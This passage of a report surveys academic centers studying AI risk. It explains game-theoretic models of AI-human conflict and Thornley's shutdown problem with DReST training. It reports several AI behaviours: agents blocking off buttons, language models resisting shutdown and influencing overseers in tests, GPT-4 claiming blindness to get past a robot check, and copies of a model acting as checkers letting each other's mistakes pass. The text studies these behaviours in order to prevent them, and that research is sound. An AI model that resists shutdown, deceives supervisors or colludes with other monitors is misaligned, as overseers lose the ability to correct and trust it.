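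Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, with "attack" covering anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, that includes shutting a system down or retraining it. Higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

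If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

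This result depends only on how the payoffs are ranked. If an unprovoked attack were worth less than peace, for instance because defense was easy, each side would attack only if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but it does not show that people will face such a conflict. They also treat humanity as one player, although a single company may gain from deleting an AI system while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

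### Why punishment and protection are not enough

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

Protecting AI systems from deletion might work in some cases. Suppose the law lets companies exploit their AI systems but not destroy them. In the original table, an AI that held back while humans attacked got nothing, and humans got 5,000. The new law transfers part of that 5,000, *t*, to the AI. The AI will obey if *t* is more than 1,000, its payoff from fighting. Humans will prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone if they keep more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein choose 1,500, which gives a peaceful but unequal result.

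If the original 5,000 had been 3,999, however, there would not be enough for both, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI might not trust the promise either. Every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up, so it could expect them to take the protection back. People who expected AI to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack while they could still win.

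### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides. AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power that it could use for its own ends. Property rights are necessary because an AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner can seize the proceeds. The proposal does not include political rights such as voting. It concerns only how AI systems respond to incentives, so it does not depend on whether they can suffer, which is the question the New York center studies.

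A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue. The rights would work indirectly, by making peace more valuable. Suppose each side expects future trade to be worth 3,000, and an attack by either side ends it. Only one cell of the table changes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
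| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 6,000; humans 6,000 |

If an AI expects humans to trade, it now does better by trading too, because 6,000 is more than 5,000. But if it expects an attack, it should still attack. Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, but strictly, a dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does. Future trade alone cannot make cooperation dominant, because it is worth nothing to a side that the other destroys. This example has two stable outcomes, peace and war, and each side must be at least 50 percent confident that the other will choose peace before it does the same.

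Each side needs less trust when the gains from trade are larger. If *V* is the value of future trade and is more than 2,000, each side should choose peace when its confidence in the other is at least 1,000/(*V* − 1,000). If *V* is 11,000, 10 percent confidence is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be astronomical, and if they are right, even deeply suspicious parties would do better to trade.

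History gives this some support, but less than they need. They point out that countries that depend on each other economically may be less likely to go to war. But they also cite the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking a rising rival before it was too late, and the countries that fought it had traded heavily with one another.

### Would rights strengthen a hostile AI?

One objection to giving AI systems rights is that a system that can own property can also buy computing power, hire people and pay for weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that if rights affect a system's behavior at all, they expect the effect to be beneficial. Rights also give AI systems something to lose, so courts can punish fraud or violence with fines, which would not deter a system without property.

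This answer works for a system whose power stays roughly constant. But trade also changes the other payoffs in the table. As an AI grows richer, it may lose less and gain more by attacking, until the payoff from an attack rises from 5,000 to 10,000 and the same future trade no longer outweighs it. A patient AI could trade peacefully for years and attack when it no longer needed its partners.

Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems may need people for longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research. It could inspect a bridge in one hour, while a person paid $20 an hour would need ten. The AI should still pay the person $200 and spend its own hour on research.

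The example works only while computing power is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $50 an hour, it would use the copy, and a person could compete only by accepting $5 an hour, which may not buy food. Comparative advantage also implies only that trading with people is better than leaving them idle. An AI that wanted their land and electricity for data centers would compare trade with conquest, and its choice would depend on how well people could defend themselves.

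The proposal therefore addresses only part of the danger that *AI Survival Stories* describes. Salib and Goldstein accept that very powerful systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. AI rights might help people through the years before such systems exist, and perhaps influence what those systems are like, but they could not restrain a system that could already win a conflict easily.

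### Could anyone enforce the rights?

A court can order a company to pay because the company has a bank account, officers and an address. An AI might consist of a million copies on servers in several countries, and a creditor would have to know which of them made the promise. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another. If the copies all have the same goals and coordinate, holding all of them liable might work, but identical copies could develop different goals as they do different jobs.

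Enforcing the rights *against* people may be harder still. A company that spends billions training a system expects to own what the system earns. Society might be safer if the system kept its earnings, but the company would have less reason to build it and a strong reason to lobby for repeal. Salib and Goldstein think rights based on trade are more credible than protections, because people benefit from honoring them. But this is much less true of a system's owners, who have the most influence over what happens to it, than of people in general.

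Two later papers try to make such rights safer or more durable:

- *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems ownership of the computing resources they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. This right would be as inalienable as a person's right over their own body. To explain why a superintelligent AI would remain loyal after getting what it wanted, the paper suggests that AI systems would need the agreement for protection from each other as well as from humans.
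- *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It argues that courts already balance rights against each other, and that an off-switch with due process would be at least as safe as one in a world where AI systems had no rights.

Protection from other AI systems is a plausible reason for loyalty if there are many systems of roughly equal strength, but a single dominant system would not need that protection. The off-switch proposal deals better with the legal worry than with the strategic one. An emergency shutdown could come before a hearing, much as police can arrest a suspect before trial. But a system that expected to lose the hearing would still have a reason to resist the shutdown.

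### Language, manipulation and communication with AI

Most of Cappelen's own work on AI is about language and thought. It includes two books with Josh Dever, one on how to make AI intelligible and one defending the view that AI systems really think, and a volume edited with Rachel Sterken on how people can communicate with AI. Much of it draws on externalism, the view that what words and thoughts mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because others in the community can tell them apart. On this view, an engineer who examined only the inside of a language model might not learn what its words refer to.

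This work has a different purpose from the papers on risk but bears on two of their proposals. One is an AI lie detector for oversight, which would compare a system's statements with its internal representation of the truth. If the system's concepts differ from human ones, the detector might report honesty or deception where there was only a difference in meaning. The other, contracts, raises the same problem in a milder form, since both parties have to understand the terms in the same way.

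The lab's interests meet most directly in the study of manipulation. Jean Gové, a research affiliate, studies manipulation by AI tools and the tools' effects on society. Near-term AI ethics covers cases such as a chatbot that flatters users into buying a subscription, but a system could also evade oversight by persuading its supervisor not to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein mention a test in which GPT-4, trying to hire a worker to get it past a check meant to keep out robots, claimed to be blind. The lie was trivial, but a supervisor who relies on what a system says could be deceived the same way.

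### What the two names predict

The AI & Humanity Lab's name gives no hint of work on extinction, while the other center's name promises little else. Small samples of their publications do not show such a contrast, judging by titles and the usual classification rule:

| | Cappelen's list of work on AI | Lingnan's sample from early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and papers | 8 | 3 |
| On catastrophic risk or alignment | 2 | 1 |
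| Of those, specifically about AI | 2 | 0 |
| Strict count | 25% | 33% |

The two on Cappelen's list are "AI Survival Stories" and "AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?", which Cappelen wrote with Dever and John Hawthorne. The one from Lingnan is Fanciullo's "Human extinction and conditional value". Of the other two Lingnan papers, one is about the timing of reproduction and the other is about imagination in the philosophy of art.

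These percentages can't be used to rank the centers. One more paper on catastrophe would raise Lingnan's share from 33 to 50 percent, and a director's publications may not be typical of a lab with six other investigators. The centers' events suggest a similar pattern, though. One of the six entries on the AI & Humanity Lab's *Upcoming Event* page was mainly about existential risk. It was a talk by David Thorstad, who is skeptical of many arguments for such risk. In autumn 2025 the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre advertised seminars on machine learning, on saving the greater number of people and on the logic of language.

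The Lingnan name is a better guide to the center's joint activities. Its online course and Yee's current grant are both about catastrophic risks. The name is less useful for predicting the fellows' papers, because most fellows also belong to a general philosophy department and publish on whatever they work on there. The HKU lab's name is broad enough to fit almost any paper on AI, and the lab's work on catastrophe depends heavily on Goldstein and Cappelen. If Goldstein left, the name would still fit, but a funder interested in AI safety would have much less reason to support the lab.

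## Oxford, Cambridge and London: institutes founded to study long-term and existential risk

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already under a hiring freeze when Lingnan University announced its center. The institute closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also in Oxford, closed in 2025, and some of its philosophers have since started a group in London. Papers from the Global Priorities Institute include one by Elliott Thornley on why an AI agent might resist shutdown and one by David Thorstad criticizing the idea that machine intelligence will rapidly grow far beyond our own.

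### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for three years, and directed it until it closed. Its researchers helped start the study of existential risk, AI alignment and AI governance. Some did early work on controlling AI agents, including a 2016 paper on agents that people can safely interrupt.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures, promised the institute up to £13.3 million, so it did not close for lack of a donor. The donation was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, but only £6 million came up front and the rest depended on hiring.

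According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024. If the terms of the 2018 gift still applied, the hiring freeze would also have kept the institute from claiming the rest of the money.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a final report in which he complains of "gradual suffocation" in the last years, as quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. He warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete, in a passage reproduced by Pablo (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. According to The Decoder, he also concedes that the institute may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty.

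The university has said much less. A spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times said that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution and made no specific complaint, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faculty objected to its research, its management or its cost. Donors can still conclude that a large gift does not protect a center whose host department can stop it from hiring.

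### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened in the same faculty in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its first director. Her successor, Eva Vivalt, explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to run it.

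The institute's website gives no reason for the closure. Its funding may have made it easier to close, because grants supported posts without tenure, which lapse unless someone keeps paying for them. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* records $3.3 million for more early-career fellows without tenure. An earlier five-year Good Ventures grant of about $3.1 million was partly for three posts of the same kind. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £2.4 million for running costs.

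The institute's website lists 101 philosophy titles, including working papers by outsiders. The institute filed 13 of them under risks from AI and 9 under digital minds. Eight titles outside those two groups mention extinction, catastrophe, human survival or existential risk. Together with the 13 on risks from AI, they make a strict count of 21 titles, or 21 percent, compared with 17 percent at the MINT Lab. Someone who read the full papers might exclude a few. Most of the other titles are about future generations, population ethics or decision theory. The digital minds group includes *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote.

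### Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. In 2023 Cambridge kept both centers but placed them in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third center, which studies human-inspired AI.

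The risk center draws on many disciplines and covers pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The philosophers who write about AI have mostly belonged to the Leverhulme Centre. Henry Shevlin, for instance, has written about consciousness in machines, and Marta Halina about what people who test AI systems can learn from research on animal minds. Most papers like these would be classed under moral status or other philosophy rather than catastrophic risk. Applicants might ask what will replace the Leverhulme money after the first ten years.

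### The new group in London

The Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics continues part of the Oxford institute's work. The group's leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both worked at the Oxford institute. Weinberg reports that the group's $5.3 million in funding came from Good Ventures, which had also funded the institute.

The group's main emphasis, transformative AI, also draws on earlier work in Oxford, where the Global Priorities Institute covered the subject in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, part of its research agenda. The London group will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings, and basic questions about value and rational choice.

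The emphasis is newer for its two leaders. Neither wrote any of the 13 papers that the Oxford institute filed under risks from AI. Mogensen's papers there were mainly about duties to the future, consciousness and welfare, and Thomas's were mainly about population ethics and probability. Several people who wrote about AI risk have left, including Thornley, who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The London group's work on AI risk will therefore depend largely on the postdocs it was hiring in October 2026.

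### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

People often answer fears about AI by saying that someone could switch a dangerous system off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, written at the Global Priorities Institute, asks how to design an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

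Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often violate the second requirement, even at a cost to themselves. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the first theorem:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Menu-independence | How the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
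| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C |
| Monotonicity | It likes a higher chance of the better result |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between results it finds equally good makes no difference to it |
| Backward induction | It predicts its own later choices and plans accordingly |
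| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens next |

Given these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Suppose a warehouse robot expects to earn 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down. If it leaves its off button alone, the chance of a shutdown is 50 percent, so it expects 7 points. Blocking the button cuts that chance to 10 percent and raises the expected score to 9.4. The robot will block the button, and would give up to 2.4 points to do so. If the payoffs were reversed, it would try to press the button itself.

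Thornley's theorems also assume completeness, which means that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other. A designer might try to make the robot value both results equally, but such a tie is fragile. If the robot valued both at 7, one extra point on either side would give it a reason to interfere.

Patience increases the danger because more patient agents will accept greater losses to manipulate the shutdown button, according to an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*. For example, suppose two agents each earn one point a day while running and nothing after shutdown. If the first values each day at 90 percent of the day before, its whole future is worth 10 points to it. If the second values each day at 99 percent of the day before, its future is worth 100. Cutting the chance of an immediate shutdown from 50 to 10 percent is therefore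 worth 4 points to the first agent and 40 to the second.

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a similar result in a different way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates their reasoning with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Only the rooms leave it further options, so agents with many different goals will tend to choose a room. Avoiding shutdown is still far from causing a catastrophe, which would require the agent to regard disempowering humanity as necessary for staying on.

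### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is the whole course of events up to the agent's shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between a shorter one and a longer one.

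Suppose an agent can either collect a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button, whereas a POST agent chooses at random. The POST agent isn't indifferent, because it would still choose at random if the second coin were worth 5, while an indifferent agent would start to favor the longer trajectory. It still cares about coins, and once it has pressed the button it will go for the one worth 4.

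It may sound as if this agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that actions in the real world seldom fix how long an agent will run. They only change the odds. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. When two actions X and Y leave the same lengths possible, the agent chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is how good X would be if the agent ran for length l, and the sum covers every possible length. The probabilities of the lengths drop out, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing them. In this example, blocking the button costs half a point:

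| | Value if shutdown is early | Value if shutdown is late | Chance that it is late | Expected value | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 4 | 50% | 3.0 | 6 |
| Block the button | 1.5 | 3.5 | 90% | 3.3 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes expected value blocks the button, and one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone.

The result depends on resistance taking effort. If blocking took none, both sums would be 6 and the rule would not favor either action. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. This is usually plausible, since resisting takes effort. But an agent might find that the program that lets people switch it off also slows down its work. Deleting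 the program would then be better at every length, so an agent following Neutrality+ would delete it.

### Teaching agents to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues have them repeat the same task many times and pay them less for lengths they have already chosen often. In round *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most it could have collected at this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.9 in their tests. Suppose there are two lengths and an agent has chosen the long one four times running. In the fifth round, the best long trajectory earns 0.9², or 0.81, and the best short one earns 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent cannot remember earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy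 is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

They called this reward function DReST and first tried it on a small grid, where an agent moved one square at a time. A round lasted four moves, or eight if the agent entered a square with a delay button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. The team trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds.

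They measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
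| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97 percent of the time, and 0.995 to a split of about 54 to 46. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others. When the team stopped adjusting for the coins' different values in another test, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other, so designers may need only a rough estimate of *m*.

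These agents were very simple, and the team tested each on the grid where it had trained. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 built from new designs. Thornley co-wrote the paper, but he was at MIT by then, so it is not Global Priorities Institute work. With two standard training algorithms, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the new grids, while ordinary agents scored 0. DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

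They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the choice between two coins. On 1,000 new prompts with higher coin values, the ordinary version always pressed the button and took the bigger coin. The DReST version pressed it on 436 of them, and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

In the most relevant test, both versions could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Across 100 scenarios, the ordinary model did so 91 percent of the time and the DReST model 47 percent. The drop is large, but the remaining 47 percent is a problem for the theory. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone offered more at a given length, so an agent that followed Neutrality+ would always have left the overseer alone. The model instead seems to choose roughly at random between resisting and complying,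 which was the original worry. It may have learned to randomize whenever a choice resembled its training, without learning to ignore the odds of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test separately whether POST training leads to Neutrality+.

### Objections to the problem and to the solution

Thorstad thinks the first theorem describes the wrong situation, because nobody in it has asked the agent to stop. A dog that would rather eat something foul than leave it may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down also gives an agent new information. If people urgently warn it that carrying on could cause a catastrophe, an agent that wants to avoid catastrophes has a good reason to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes will also not be indifferent between obeying and ignoring them, so the sixth assumption in the table fails.

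This is a good objection if the agent cares what people want. But Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents may not care. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disappoints people is still very different from one that would ignore an emphatic warning and destroy them. They therefore disagree less about the theorem than about how badly training is likely to go wrong.

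Experiments have not settled this. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad takes this to suggest that clear requests matter a great deal, and notes that no catastrophe was at stake in the study. Both points are fair, but the second also means that the study can't show how a model with strong goals of its own would respond when it had much more to lose.

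Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse. On the first grid, a perfectly neutral agent would collect an average of 2.5 points and an ordinary one 3. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the later coin becomes more valuable. The proportional loss is limited, however. With two possible run lengths, a perfectly neutral agent that takes the best coin each time still gets at least half of what the better length offers.

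Outside the grid, the drawback should take a different form. Cullen and colleagues compare a Neutrality+ agent to a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person could still work hard and well, but would see no point in going to the doctor. A neutral agent might likewise neglect its own maintenance, so people would have to do it. For most uses that seems a minor drawback, if the training works.

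The largest uncertainty is whether the approach would work on advanced systems. Thornley and colleagues accept that robust neutrality might be as hard to teach as good values, in which case it would be useless as a backup. They expect it to be easier because it is simple and because developers can readily observe how long an agent chose to run. A neutral agent might also build other agents that are not neutral, but it should not give anything up to hide them, so people would have a fair chance of noticing.

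### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Thorstad had earlier questioned a different part of the case for existential risk. "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which the Global Priorities Institute lists under 2024, questions the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than any human. For that to happen, each improvement has to lead quickly to the next, and this has to continue for a long time.

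Thorstad argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that its defenders have not produced the evidence it requires. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Progress in one part of a system soon runs into bottlenecks in another, and computing eventually meets physical limits. Intelligence may also grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. Computer chips are the standard example. Their transistor density doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s this took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

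One reply is that ideas can become harder to find without progress slowing down, provided that the number of researchers grows fast enough. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and every doubling of the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. If the first doubling takes 12 months, what happens next depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

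| Research needed for each doubling | Time for the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the previous one | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice the previous one | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times the previous one | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Progress speeds up whenever the factor is below two. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about twenty doublings is a factor of only about 1.15 per doubling, so the history of chips, taken alone, would fit the first row better than the last. It therefore gives Thorstad less support than it seems to. But the calculation doesn't cover his other points, that a thousand copies of a researcher may duplicate each other's work and that all of them may have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

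Evidence from 2025 supports both sides. That May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had made a key operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. AI systems could therefore already contribute to their own improvement, and calling the process hypothetical is no longer a sufficient objection. However, the change cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent, which illustrates the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

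The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that agents can do difficult technical work without step-by-step help, which makes the idea of automated researchers more credible. But to find the factor in the table, which the incident doesn't provide, researchers would need to track how much work each successive improvement takes once AI systems do most of it, and how often those systems have to wait for computing power.

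## Pittsburgh: conceptual research on safe AI at Carnegie Mellon

Like Thornley in Oxford, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh try to work out in theory how advanced AI agents will behave. The university's center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) looks for problems that AI systems do not yet have, and its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) studies how AI agents should deal with each other.

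### Thinking ahead of the experiments

According to CoRe Safe AI, early safety researchers either worked on the AI of their day, such as self-driving cars, or theorized about systems that did not exist, using abstract concepts such as agents and the pursuit of power. Capable language models then made experiments possible. "Alignment", for instance, now has a concrete form in the fine-tuning of chatbots. The center welcomes these experiments and wants theorists to learn from them. But it warns that people who study only today's systems may overlook future problems, which it aims to identify in advance.

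The best reason to agree is that experiments can test only existing systems, and only for faults that somebody has thought of. A company could test one chatbot for years without learning how a million copies of it would bargain with one another. Somebody has to ask that question before anyone can test it, and theorists can start working on it before the copies are in use.

One reply is that concepts formed without experiments have often failed to fit real AI systems. Older arguments about AI risk focused on machines that would take requests too literally, as in the story of King Midas. Current chatbots usually understand what a user means, and Lazar thinks their weakness is that they do not consistently act on it. Similarly, the language model that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about shutdown still often tried to influence its overseer, contrary to the theory.

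However, theorists have also been right. In 2016 they were writing about agents that people can safely interrupt, years before language models resisted shutdown in tests. A few hits and misses don't give a success rate, so the reply works better as advice to revise a concept as soon as there is a system to try it on. The center accepts this advice in principle. A funder could check whether the center follows it by looking for papers in which an experimental result changed a definition or an argument.

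The center's interest in later problems is compatible with the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, as long as the center doesn't treat harm from future systems as the only kind that counts.

The center's money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had supported both of the Oxford institutes that closed. The center's home page doesn't give the amount or end date of the funding, both of which a job applicant would want to know. It also doesn't list a director, start date or host department, though the site runs on the computer science school's web server. Judging by the center's stated purpose, most of its papers should pass the strict test, but confirming that would require reading them.

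### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

Vincent Conitzer directs FOCAL. In 2022, Carnegie Mellon University announced that he had come from Duke University, with his main appointment in Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department. He also held a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Carnegie Mellon's page *Vincent Conitzer* still lists that post as current, but the institute's page *institute alumni* gives its dates as 2020 to 2025.

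The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the lab $500,000 in start-up funding for 2021 to 2025. The Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million, according to the foundation's *Announcements*.

The lab studies situations in which each AI agent does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Conitzer calls these "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" in a 2023 talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. A research agenda of the same title, by Conitzer and Oesterheld, proposes a game theory for advanced AI agents, which differ from the agents that game theorists usually study. Designers could use the differences to avoid some tragedies. But with such agents, Conitzer writes in the Future of Life Institute's *prof vincent conitzer*, researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even belief start to fail, and he recommends philosophy as one of the places to start again.

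Unlike humans, AI agents can sometimes be simulated exactly, because people have their code. An agent that knows this can't be sure whether it is in the real world or in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a paper from FOCAL, examines what would happen if two agents watched a simulation of themselves before acting. The simulated agents would first have watched a simulation of their own, and so on.

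Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they play only once, each agent does better by defecting. But if an agent inside a simulation defects, the agents one level up will see this and may defect in turn.

Suppose that they would, and that each agent cares only about points in the real world and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is in a simulation. Cooperating is then worth 3 points, and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6. The agent should cooperate whenever it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above 50 percent.

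The paper shows that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game infinitely often, so economists' "folk theorems" about repeated games apply to it. According to these theorems, patient players can sustain cooperation because they can punish a defector later, but many worse outcomes, including permanent defection, are also possible. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. An agent that could tell a simulation from reality would have no reason to behave well in reality.

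FOCAL and the center are both interested in problems that barely arise with today's systems, but the center's home page does not mention FOCAL. Their funding also seems separate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Conitzer and two of his coauthors thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund of Jaan Tallinn's for financial support, but not Coefficient Giving. One paper's acknowledgments are weak evidence, and the two units may well share people. Still, a shared location in Pittsburgh is not enough reason to credit the center with FOCAL's papers. Many of those papers would be borderline under the classification rule anyway, since their conclusions are about games and only part of the argument concerns risk.

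### Newcomb's problem

Two copies of the same model usually make the same choice, so each copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should act on such evidence. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. If it expected the player to take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

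| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whatever the player chooses, the expected values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
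- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the player should take one box.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action can bring about, and nothing the player does now can change what is in the closed box. Let *q* be the chance that it contains the million:

- one box: *q* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

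One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do tend to leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards people for the kind of person they are, not for choosing wisely, and that a friend who could see into the closed box would always advise taking both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, taking both boxes was the most popular answer, at about 39 percent. The general public is split roughly evenly.

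Whether copies cooperate also depends on which decision theory they follow. In the game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose two copies choose alike 90 percent of the time. An agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, because its choice has no effect on the other copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate, so the question already has some practical importance.

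But cooperation between copies is not always good for people. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the checker might let mistakes pass because it expects its own checker to do the same.

### How language models answer

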